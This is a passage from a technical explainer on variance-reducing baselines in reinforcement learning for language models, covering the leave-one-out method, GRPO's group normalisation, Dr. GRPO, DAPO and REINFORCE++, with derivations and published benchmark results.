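The leave-one-out baseline is a noisy estimate of μ, the policy's mean reward on the prompt. It averages K − 1 independent rewards, each with variance σ², so its mean squared distance from μ is σ²/(K − 1). Because it is independent of the response's own reward, this noise adds to the variance of that reward:

E(R_i − b_i)² = σ² + σ²/(K − 1) = σ² K/(K − 1)

For K = 2 the result is 2σ², the same as for a single random response used as a baseline. It approaches σ² as the group grows.

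Titsias and Shi prove a more general result about the whole gradient estimate. They split it into the estimate from subtracting the true mean μ and a remainder caused by errors in the baselines. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Subtracting the leave-one-out baseline therefore can never give an estimate with lower variance than subtracting μ.

This simplifies if the length of the score vector is unrelated to the reward and the true gradient for the prompt is short compared with the noise in the estimate from one response. The contributions of different responses are then almost uncorrelated, so averaging K of them divides the variance by K. The group's gradient variance is therefore proportional to σ²/(K − 1). If μ were known, it would be proportional to σ²/K, which is smaller by a factor of K/(K − 1).

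For the prompt with a success rate of 0.3, where σ² = 0.21, the variances (in units of the mean squared length of the score vector) are:

| K | No baseline | Leave-one-out | True mean | Ratio K/(K − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.053 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 1.07 |

Having to estimate the mean doubles the variance with two responses but adds only 7 per cent with sixteen, so a better estimate would then reduce the variance only slightly.

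Subtracting the full group mean without correcting the scale gives a smaller variance, σ²(K − 1)/K², which is lower even than with the true mean. This is not a real gain, because the gradient shrinks along with the noise and the ratio between them is the same as with the leave-one-out baseline.

The table also shows that a group of two does worse on this prompt than no baseline at all. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, the variance is p/K without a baseline and p(1 − p)/(K − 1) with the leave-one-out baseline. The baseline helps if

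p(1 − p)/(K − 1) < p/K

which simplifies to p > 1/K. A group of eight needs a success rate above 12.5 per cent, and a group of sixteen needs one above 6.25 per cent. Put differently, the policy must get more than one response per group right on average. This rule is a calculation from the two assumptions above, not a published theorem.

The leave-one-out baseline adds noise in groups with exactly one correct response. Without a baseline, only the correct response affects the update. With the baseline, the correct response keeps its weight of 1, but the wrong responses get small negative weights. In groups with two or more correct responses, the baseline reduces the sum of the squared weights.

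The leave-one-out baseline does little harm on hard prompts. With eight responses, it raises the variance by at most 14 per cent compared with using no baseline, however low the success rate. On a prompt that the policy gets right nine times in ten, it makes the variance almost nine times smaller. It is therefore worth using overall, since a training set usually mixes hard and easy prompts and the policy improves over time. The greedy baseline is much riskier. On the hard prompt it can raise the mean squared multiplier to 0.70, while a leave-one-out baseline from four responses gives 0.28.

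These figures depend on the assumption about score vectors. Without it, the true mean may not be the best baseline. Richter and colleagues show that the leave-one-out baseline is still close to the best possible one in certain variational inference problems. Titsias and Shi achieved lower variance than the true-mean baseline by adding further corrections, but these use the gradient of the reward with respect to the sample, which doesn't exist when the reward comes from a program that checks an answer.

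### A test on image captions

Luo compared the leave-one-out baseline with the greedy one on COCO, the dataset that Rennie and colleagues had used for SCST. Both methods sampled five captions per image, and both started from models that had already learned to predict the words of human captions. SCST also had to write the greedy caption, so the leave-one-out version was slightly faster. It scored higher on all four network architectures:

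| Architecture | CIDEr with greedy baseline | CIDEr with leave-one-out baseline |
|---|---|---|
| FC (no attention) | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Att2in (attention) | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| UpDown (attention) | 122.7 | 123.9 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |

In a separate experiment, Luo trained UpDown from five different starting models, with a larger batch and a longer schedule. The leave-one-out baseline scored higher in all five comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, with a mean of 127.9 against 127.3. The gain of 3.0 points on the Transformer is far larger than the differences between random seeds in that experiment, but the gain of 0.8 on the simplest network is less certain.

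The advantage on UpDown was thus about half as large under the longer schedule, as expected if the benefit comes from lower variance. Both baselines give the same gradient on average, and a larger batch averages out some of the noise that a worse baseline leaves.

Luo also measured the gradient variance directly. After each epoch, Luo went through the training images, computed one gradient per batch, took the variance of each parameter's gradient across batches, and averaged these variances over all parameters. The average was lower with the leave-one-out baseline throughout training. Batches contain different images, so part of this variance comes from differences between images, which no baseline can remove. Sampling noise must therefore have fallen by a larger proportion than the measured variance.

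UpDown scored 122.1 with a single random caption as the baseline, and the greedy baseline scored between that and the leave-one-out baseline from a group of five. The mean squared multiplier is 2σ² for the single caption and 1.25σ² for leave-one-out. If the baselines differed only in their noise, the greedy caption's reward was typically between half a standard deviation and one standard deviation from the mean. The order of the scores fits the theory, but one run for each variant is not enough to settle this.

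### The gradient as an average over pairs

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrote the estimator as an average over all pairs of responses in the group. The contribution of responses i and j is

½ (R_i − R_j) [∇log π(y_i) − ∇log π(y_j)]

A pair of responses with equal rewards contributes nothing. If one response is right and the other wrong, the pair pushes the policy towards the right one and away from the wrong one. In a group of four with one correct response, three of the six pairs contribute, and the average over all six equals the leave-one-out estimate exactly.

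An average of this kind is called a U-statistic. It averages a function over every subset of a fixed size, in this case every pair of responses, and the order of the responses doesn't affect the function's value. Wassily Hoeffding developed the theory of U-statistics in 1948, and Zhou and colleagues use it to analyse the gradient. Although the paper's title refers to GRPO, its main theorems concern the leave-one-out version, which omits division by the standard deviation, repeated updates on the same batch and the KL penalty. A supplement extends part of the analysis to those features.

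Hoeffding's theory splits the estimate into the true gradient and two uncorrelated errors. The first equals the error of an "oracle" that subtracts the true mean reward, and its mean square falls as 1/K. The second comes from estimating that mean, and its mean square falls as 1/K². For any bounded reward, the leave-one-out estimate therefore approaches the oracle's accuracy as the group grows. The simple calculation above has the same form, since σ²/(K − 1) equals σ²/K plus σ²/[K(K − 1)]. The U-statistic result is more general because it does not assume that the length of the score vector is unrelated to the reward.

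A further theorem assumes that the squared length of the score vector is uncorrelated with the reward. Under this assumption, no baseline that depends only on the prompt has a lower error for large groups. Zhou and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to the success of algorithms such as PPO that use the expected reward as a baseline. This evidence is indirect, because those algorithms could work well even if their baseline were only close to the best.

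The oracle that Zhou and colleagues describe as having access to the true value function uses only the expected reward at the prompt. A perfect PPO critic would also provide the expected reward for every unfinished response, so a comparison with this oracle doesn't show that group sampling is as good as a perfect critic. In the example of the two approaches, those additional values lowered the mean squared multiplier for later tokens from 0.21 to 0.085. Enlarging the group can't provide that reduction, because it only improves the estimate of one number for the whole prompt.

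### How large a group should be

Larger groups give better baselines, but with a fixed number of responses they also mean fewer prompts. Suppose each update uses N responses in total, spread over N/K prompts. By the analysis of Zhou and colleagues, the squared error of the gradient is then governed by

c₁K/N + c₂/N + c₃/(NK)

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt. It favours small groups, because with fewer prompts the update depends more on which ones happened to come up. The term with c₂ is the oracle's sampling noise, which does not depend on the group size. The term with c₃ is the extra error from estimating the mean, and it favours large groups. The sum is smallest at

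K* = √(c₃/c₁)

N does not appear in this formula, so a larger budget should go entirely to more prompts. The best group size still depends on the model and the data.

Zhou and colleagues need stronger assumptions to get from the error of one gradient to the quality of the trained policy. The average reward must be a smooth function of the parameters, and its gradient must be large wherever the policy is far from the best achievable. The second condition is doubtful for language models, because a policy that almost never answers correctly is far from the best, but its gradient is close to zero. The formula for K* also gives the group size that minimises an upper bound on the remaining shortfall in reward, but that size may not minimise the shortfall itself. The paper therefore also derives the distribution of the shortfall after many updates. This distribution again approaches the oracle's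 for large groups, but only under still stricter conditions on the shape of the reward near its maximum.

The paper's experiment on gradient error supports the theory well. Zhou and colleagues generated 500 arithmetic questions and measured the error of three estimators on versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with groups of 4 to 64. The estimator without a baseline always had the largest error and the oracle the smallest. The leave-one-out estimator was close to the oracle with groups of eight and nearly indistinguishable from it with groups of 32 or 64.

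The evidence on the best group size is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 1,024 responses per update and groups of 4 to 128. They repeated each setting five times. Groups of 32 gave the highest accuracy at four of the five points they checked during training, but groups of 16 came very close at two of those four, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

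On MATH, a harder set of problems, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting. The best group size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 responses per update and 128 with 4,096, although in theory it should not change. They suspect that the limited supply of prompts explains the shift, but it could equally be chance. With 4,096 responses, the accuracies for all six group sizes were between 76.7 and 77.6 per cent. With 1,024, accuracy fell from 76.8 to 74.9 per cent as the group grew from four to eight, then rose to 77.5 per cent at sixteen, whereas the formula gives a smooth curve.

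Such small differences are plausible for groups of sixteen or more. If the total number of responses per update is fixed, going from 16 to 128 responses per prompt lowers the sampling noise by only about 6 per cent, based on the ratio K/(K − 1), and cuts the number of prompts in each update to an eighth.

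## Group normalisation in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, much as the leave-one-out method does, and then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The division changes how much each prompt contributes to training, and researchers disagree about whether to keep it.

### The algorithm

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. They dropped PPO's critic to save memory and computation, and because it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

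A GRPO training step goes as follows:

1. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy, and record the probability of every token.
2. Score the responses, which gives R₁, …, R_K.
3. Compute each response's advantage, Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ̂, where R̄ is the mean of the K rewards and σ̂ is their standard deviation.
4. Give every token of response i the same advantage Âᵢ.
5. Change the parameters to increase the objective

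(1/K) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σ_t { min[ρ Âᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ] − β D }

Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability recorded in step 1, and the clipping works as in PPO. D is a per-token estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model.

Shao and colleagues trained on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 responses to each and scoring them with a learned reward model. They made only one update per batch of responses, so clipping had no effect. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. These gains come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much dividing by the group's standard deviation contributed.

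GRPO also has a version for rewards on individual reasoning steps. It normalises all the step rewards in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. With a single final reward, this reduces to the algorithm above.

### Where the KL penalty goes

In RLOO, as Ahmadian and colleagues used it, the KL penalty is part of each response's reward, so it enters the baseline and the advantage. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward and subtracts it as a separate term, βD. Shao and colleagues chose this to keep the advantage simple to calculate.

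*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales a penalty included in the reward, but not one added afterwards. If the standard deviation is 0.33, the division triples the weight of the reward, which changes its balance with a separate penalty as much as cutting β to a third would. A standard deviation of 0.5 has the same effect as halving β. The separate penalty is therefore relatively weakest on prompts where the responses nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, since the standard deviation is smallest there.

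If the reward included a small penalty and all eight responses in a group were correct, their total rewards would differ only in the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation would then inflate these small differences into advantages about as large as those in a group with both correct and incorrect responses.

### One group of eight

The figures below use the population standard deviation, which is the square root of the mean squared deviation from R̄. When rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the K responses are correct, it equals √(k(K − k)) / K. With eight responses, it is 0.33 if one or seven are correct and 0.5 if four are. Each cell gives the advantage of a correct response, then that of a wrong one.

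| Correct answers | GRPO | Mean subtraction only | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 | +1, −0.14 |
| 4 of 8 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.57, −0.57 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.125, −0.875 | +0.14, −1 |

The leave-one-out values are 8/7 of the mean-subtracted values in every row. GRPO's values are three times the mean-subtracted values in the first and last rows but twice them in the middle row, and no single learning rate can compensate for this difference in scaling.

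*DeepSeekMath* does not specify whether its formula uses the population or the sample standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses the population version. *SPPO* (2026) uses the sample version, which divides the sum of squared deviations by K − 1 instead of K. For a group of eight, the sample version makes every GRPO advantage about 6 per cent smaller, so +2.65 becomes +2.47. This factor is the same for every group of that size and has little practical importance.

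GRPO advantages do not depend on the scale of the rewards. Rewards of −1 and 1 give the same advantages as 0 and 1. This is convenient, but it discards information when rewards are graded. In a group of two, the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 5 or by 0.01.

### What the division changes

Bay and Yearick derive a simple formula for the update from one group with 0/1 rewards. Let Δ be the average score vector of the correct responses minus the average score vector of the wrong ones. Without the KL term, clipping or division by length, the updates are

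mean subtraction: σ̂² Δ

GRPO: σ̂ Δ

Both updates push the policy away from the wrong responses and towards the correct ones, and differ only in length. With mean subtraction, the coefficient is 0.11 for a group with one correct answer in eight and 0.25 for an evenly split group, a ratio of 44 per cent. With GRPO, the coefficients are 0.33 and 0.5, a ratio of 66 per cent. The division therefore shifts weight towards prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

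For large groups, this corresponds to a different training objective. As K grows, the group's mean approaches the prompt's success rate p, and its standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)). The expected update becomes

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Mean subtraction climbs the average success rate, while GRPO climbs the average of 2 arcsin √p. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

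Raising a success rate from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the GRPO objective, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 or from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.34. All three improvements increase the average success rate by the same amount.

The arcsine function increases with p, so for any one prompt both objectives favour more correct answers. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this also holds for finite groups, where GRPO maximises a different increasing function of p. The choice of objective matters when an update that helps one prompt hurts another, which can happen because all prompts share the same parameters. The weights then determine which prompts improve first and which get worse.

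In small groups, GRPO shifts weight towards prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 much less than the arcsine formula implies. The formula gives a weight of 4.6 at a success rate of 0.05 and 2 at 0.5. Bay and Yearick calculate that with groups of eight, the expected update reaches only 54 per cent of its large-group size at 0.05 and 93 per cent at 0.5, which makes the actual weights about 2.5 and 1.9. At 0.05, most groups of eight contain no correct answer and so contribute nothing. Reaching 95 per cent of the large-group update takes 69 responses at 0.05 and 11 at 0.5. Increasing the group size therefore changes GRPO's objective as well as its noise, whereas with the leave-one-out method it changes only the noise.

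Bay and Yearick also estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the gradient from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. They then simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own trainable success rate. GRPO raised the success rates of the hardest prompts, while mean subtraction alone stalled on them. But the prompts shared no parameters, so the simulation could not show whether the extra weight on hard prompts harms performance on others.

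### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this reweighting a difficulty bias and remove the division. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), also removes the division by the length of each response.

A response's score vector is a sum over its tokens. GRPO's factor 1/Tᵢ turns this sum into an average, so each token of a long response has less influence. If two wrong responses have the same advantage but one has 200 tokens and the other has 800, each token of the longer response gets a quarter of the weight. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty for a wrong response by making it longer. Among correct responses, shorter ones get stronger reinforcement per token.

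Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of by the length of each response. The result is PPO's clipped update with a group-mean baseline. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula does not include it. So the length problem does not depend on whether the baseline comes from a critic or a group.

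One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using questions from MATH and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. At first, response length and reward rose together under both methods. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, without a loss of accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical training showed the same difference in length.

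This is good evidence for the length correction, at least in small models. It is much weaker evidence against dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once and the clearest change was in length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that removing the standard deviation also shrinks the advantages, by nearly a factor of three in groups of eight with one correct answer and by up to a factor of ten in groups of 64 to 128. The Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's gradient, compensates for most of a uniform change, but the factor varies between groups.

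Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The model scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 16.7 per cent for the base model with the same prompt format. This shows that training works well without either division, but not that it works better than GRPO.

The growth in response length has other possible causes. Liu and colleagues measured responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained with GRPO, and from the base model it started from. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones before training and 1.65 times as long afterwards, although both had become about eight times longer. If the length bias were the main cause, one might expect wrong answers to have grown faster than correct ones. The comparison is rough because the trained model fails on a different, probably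 harder, set of questions.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, changed the length normalisation in a similar way but kept the standard deviation. They divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. They were concerned about good responses as well as bad ones, because the original formula also weakens learning from long, correct reasoning. On a 32-billion-parameter model, this change raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42 per cent, but they report that it made training more stable.

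### The case for keeping the standard deviation

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. A safe step is shorter where the curvature is high, because the gradient changes quickly there. They prove, for a simplified policy, that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its reward. The curvature is therefore low for prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong, so a longer step is safe, and dividing by their small standard deviation lengthens it.

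They then derive upper bounds on how long training takes to make each prompt's gradient small. GRPO's bound is lower than that of mean subtraction if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. For a single prompt, this means a success rate below 0.2 or above 0.8. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct response to each question and no interference between prompts. In a real training run, the gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular at first but became increasingly coupled, so the last assumption gradually failed. A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee faster training.

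Ge and colleagues compared three options with groups of eight: dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, and not dividing. These experiments are more informative, because the methods share a baseline and an optimiser and differ only in the division.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, dividing by the group's own standard deviation gave the highest accuracy on the training questions. After 300 steps, it led the version without division by about 3 percentage points on an easier set and 7 on a harder one, and the lead later narrowed but did not disappear. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the harder MATH questions, the three options ranked in the same order on a separate set of competition problems, though this was a single run. When the training set also included easy questions, most of which the model could already solve, the results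 were too close to rank the options over three runs.

The 7-billion-parameter experiments also included a variant that selects prompts in proportion to their estimated standard deviation and then applies GRPO's division. With exact standard deviations, the two factors cancel, because a prompt with half the standard deviation is selected half as often but has its gradient scaled up twice as much. On average, the variant therefore maximises the plain success rate. It had a small lead on the largely solved training set, where it avoided sampling solved prompts. That lead cannot come from the arcsine objective, which suggests that choosing prompts well can matter more than how they are weighted afterwards.

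### Groups with identical rewards

A group whose rewards are all equal gives no gradient, as with the leave-one-out baseline. The standard deviation of the rewards is zero, so implementations either set the advantages to zero or add a small constant to the denominator, which has the same result.

A group of K answers gives no gradient if all are correct or all are wrong, which happens with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K for a success rate p. Bay and Yearick calculate that, averaged over the success rates recorded in Big-Math, 44 per cent of groups of eight would give no gradient. The share of all-correct groups usually rises during training as the policy learns to solve more prompts. Mishra and colleagues see this as an advantage because it automatically concentrates training on prompts at the edge of the policy's ability. But each batch also contains fewer informative groups, which makes the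 gradient noisier.

DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Yu and colleagues used batches of 512 prompts with 16 responses each. If 44 per cent of groups are all correct or all wrong, filling a batch requires sampling about 1.8 times as many groups. They report that total training time hardly changed, because the slowest responses dominated generation time and the policy needed fewer steps.

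They added their changes to GRPO one at a time, starting from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The final step, adding dynamic sampling, gives the largest gain, at 8 points. This is its effect on top of the other changes, and adding the changes in a different order might divide the gains differently.

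*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not accuracy, and needed more samples. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. DAPO's filter discards whole groups, so it never leaves only the inferior responses. Either the experiment used a different filter or the explanation is wrong, so the result is weak evidence about DAPO.

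*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises the more serious objection that filtering biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty, because hard prompts rarely produce a mixed group and are nearly always discarded. Filtering does change the composition of the batch in this way, but it does not change the direction of the expected gradient, provided the algorithm draws replacement prompts at random from the same training set. Suppose a prompt produces a mixed group with probability q. Its share of the filtered batch is proportional to q, but its average update per group is larger by a factor of 1/q, because the groups that contribute no update have been removed. These factors cancel, so every prompt's expected contribution is multiplied by the same number, which is one divided by the overall share of mixed groups.

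Dynamic sampling in effect enlarges the batch as more groups become uninformative. This reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average direction. *Reinforce-Ada* correctly notes that it does not recover a signal from hard prompts. Doing so requires more responses to those prompts, so the paper proposes adapting the number of responses to each prompt.

### Bias in the advantage and bias in the gradient

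*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) proves that dropping uninformative groups biases the advantages in the remaining groups. The main result covers mean subtraction with 0/1 rewards. It compares each estimated advantage, R − R̄, with R − p, where p is the true success rate.

For a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the group mean R̄ averages 0.1 over all groups. But 43 per cent of groups have no correct answer, and excluding them raises the average to 0.176, so the remaining advantages are 0.076 too low on average. For prompts with a success rate above one half, the advantages are too high on average. If the success rate is below 1/8, the advantages are too low in every mixed group, because one correct answer makes the group mean at least 1/8. Yang and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

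This bias is in the advantages within mixed groups. Averaged over all groups, the gradient still has the right direction. In the same example, a wrong response should have an advantage of −0.1, but in mixed groups it averages −0.168. However, 48 per cent of wrong responses occur in groups where every response is wrong, and there the advantage is zero. The average over all wrong responses is therefore −0.0875, exactly 7/8 of the correct value. Correct responses average 0.7875, which is also 7/8 of their correct value of 0.9. The factor of 7/8 comes from using the full group mean, and the leave-one-out baseline removes it.

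The dropped groups would have contributed zero, so ignoring them leaves the sum unchanged. Replacing them, as DAPO does, rescales the expected gradient without changing its direction. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the unconditional group baseline is unbiased, but their paper's title omits this qualification.

They also propose a correction that tracks the policy's average performance over time and adjusts each advantage according to the prompt's difficulty. It strengthens the signal from hard prompts, and they report consistent gains on five mathematics benchmarks from adding it to GRPO and its variants. The gains may well be real, but the argument from bias doesn't explain them, because mean subtraction already follows the average success rate. Giving hard prompts more weight changes the objective, much as GRPO's division does.

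Subtracting the group mean biases the full gradient if one response's reward depends on the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, study rewards that include a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus, so subtracting the mean cancels it. In a group of eight, the bonus keeps 3/7 of its proper weight.

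In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model was trained to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions. With two samples per question, mean subtraction increased the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while an estimator that credits each response with its effect on the whole group reduced it to 0.08. The leave-one-out baseline fails in the same way as mean subtraction, because in this setting the rewards of the other responses depend on the response being evaluated.

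### Normalising over the whole batch

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, replace the group's standard deviation with that of the whole batch. The method has two versions.

The basic version can work with a single response per prompt, so the same number of responses covers more prompts. It puts the KL penalty in the reward, as PPO does, then normalises the advantages by subtracting their batch mean and dividing by their batch standard deviation. But its baseline is an average over all prompts in the batch, so it can be far from the expected reward on a particular prompt.

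The version for harder tasks samples a group, subtracts the group's mean, and then normalises over the batch. The advantages in each group already add up to zero, so subtracting the batch mean has little further effect. The batch's standard deviation is the same for all prompts, and Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *ViRA*, a paper on training visual agents, that such a common scale changes the length of the step but not its direction. This version therefore optimises the average success rate, as the leave-one-out method does, with a step size that adjusts to the spread of the rewards.

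Hu and colleagues make three arguments against dividing by the group's own standard deviation. The first, correctly, is that this biases the estimate, because each response's reward affects both the numerator and the denominator. The bias nearly vanishes when the standard deviation is computed over a large batch, because one response barely affects it.

No GRPO advantage can exceed √(K − 1) in size, or 2.65 in a group of eight, so the second argument, that advantages "explode" when all the rewards in a group are similar, is wrong. But if a reward model gives eight equally good responses slightly different scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this noise into advantages of ordinary size. Batch-wide normalisation keeps them small. The problem hardly arises with rewards of 0 or 1, because the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is at least 0.33.

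Their third argument is that GRPO rewards a response for beating its group, which they say leads to overfitting on particular prompts. Mean subtraction and the leave-one-out baseline also compare responses within the group, so the argument does not single out the division. The evidence for it comes mainly from their experiments:

| Task and measure | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| General chat, Arena-Hard score | 46.8 | 46.7 |
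| Logic puzzles, average score | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2024, at least one of 8 answers correct (%) | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| AMC 2023, at least one of 8 answers correct (%) | 59.22 | 60.47 |
| MATH-500, single answer (%) | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average accuracy (%) | 22.58 | 24.10 |

The last row uses the version that subtracts the group mean. On general chat, REINFORCE++ tied with GRPO, although it sampled one response per prompt and GRPO sampled four. RLOO scored 44.6 and ReMax 45.1. REINFORCE++ showed its clearest gain on the logic puzzles, where GRPO did well on small puzzles but fell behind on those with four or more characters. Most of the other differences are small, and GRPO scored best on MATH-500.

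When trained on only 30 questions from AIME 2024, GRPO reached 95 per cent on those questions but solved none of the AIME 2025 questions with a single attempt at each. REINFORCE++ reached 71 per cent on the training questions and 2.5 per cent on AIME 2025. With sixteen attempts at each AIME 2025 question, GRPO scored 0.4 per cent and REINFORCE++ scored 40 per cent. These results support the claim about overfitting when the training set is tiny, but developers normally train on thousands of questions.

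On general chat, Hu and colleagues also found that GRPO's reward rose quickly, but its policy moved quickly away from the reference model. REINFORCE++ achieved strong rewards with a much smaller KL divergence, which they interpreted as greater stability and less exploitation of the reward model. But the methods also handle the KL penalty differently, so the standard deviation may not explain the difference.

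The same difficulty affects the result with Python tools, because REINFORCE++ used another KL estimate there. GRPO's estimate for a token is

D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

where π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. D is never negative, and its average is the KL divergence. Its gradient is less well behaved. Differentiating D multiplies the token's gradient by 1 − π_ref/π, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence needs the factor log(π/π_ref). The two nearly agree while the models are close. If the reference model makes a token ten times as probable as the policy does, they are −9 and −2.3. Hu and colleagues therefore use ½[log(π/π_ref)]², which has the right factor.

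ScaleRL, which ran experiments of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, found that batch-wide normalisation had slightly better final performance and compute efficiency than group normalisation. Ge and colleagues changed only the standard deviation and found that group normalisation did better on GSM8K and on the harder MATH questions. With results this close, the better choice may depend on the model and on how much the prompts differ in difficulty.

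## Baselines that lower variance further, and samples from an older policy

The group mean and the leave-one-out baseline both estimate μ, the policy's mean reward on the prompt. Subtracting μ minimises the variance only if the length of the score vector is unrelated to the reward, so some researchers subtract a different number. Others keep μ but try to estimate it with less noise. Both approaches need changes if an older version of the policy wrote the responses.

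### The variance-minimising baseline

Let q be the squared length of a response's score vector, ‖∇log π(y)‖². A valid baseline leaves the expected gradient alone, so minimising the variance comes down to minimising the mean squared size of the estimate:

E[(R − b)² q] = E[R² q] − 2b E[R q] + b² E[q]

This is a parabola in b, and its lowest point is

b* = E[R q] / E[q]

The best baseline is therefore the average reward, with each response weighted in proportion to q. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Weaver and Tao (2001) and to Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter. Equivalently, b* = μ + Cov(R, q) / E[q], so the best baseline is above the mean if high-reward responses tend to have longer score vectors, and below it if they tend to have shorter ones.

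If q is 1 for correct responses and 2 for wrong ones, then for the prompt that the policy answers correctly three times in ten, b* = 0.3 / 1.7, or about 0.18. The mean squared size of the estimate is 0.300 without a baseline, 0.273 with the mean and 0.247 with b*, so the best baseline improves on the mean by about 10 per cent. For rewards of 0 or 1, the improvement is greatest at a success rate of one half, where it is 11 per cent if q differs by a factor of two between right and wrong responses, and 36 per cent if by a factor of four. The mean is a reasonable choice unless the score vectors differ a lot in length.

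In extreme cases it is a very bad one. Suppose the policy can write only two responses, and its single parameter is the log-odds of the right one. If p is the probability of the right response, the scores of the right and wrong responses are 1 − p and −p. The best baseline is 1 − p. With it, either response gives exactly the true gradient, p(1 − p), so the variance is zero.

At p = 0.9, the best baseline is 0.1, while the mean reward is 0.9. The variance is 0.058 with the mean as baseline and 0.0009 with no baseline. The wrong response is rare, so its score vector is long, and subtracting the mean also gives it the larger multiplier. Like the two-response case in the ReMax paper, this example probably overstates the problem for language models.

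Computing q is difficult in practice because it requires each response's gradient separately, while training normally sums the gradients of all the responses in a batch. Most methods therefore approximate q.

### Weighting by response length

Hao and colleagues replace q with the number of tokens. They assume that the gradients of different tokens are nearly perpendicular and that their lengths follow the same distribution throughout. The squared length of the sum is then roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and the baseline for a group becomes

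b = Σ TᵢRᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

where Tᵢ is the length of response i. If one correct response has 200 tokens and three wrong ones have 600 each, the baseline is 200 / 2,000 = 0.1, compared with a group mean of 0.25.

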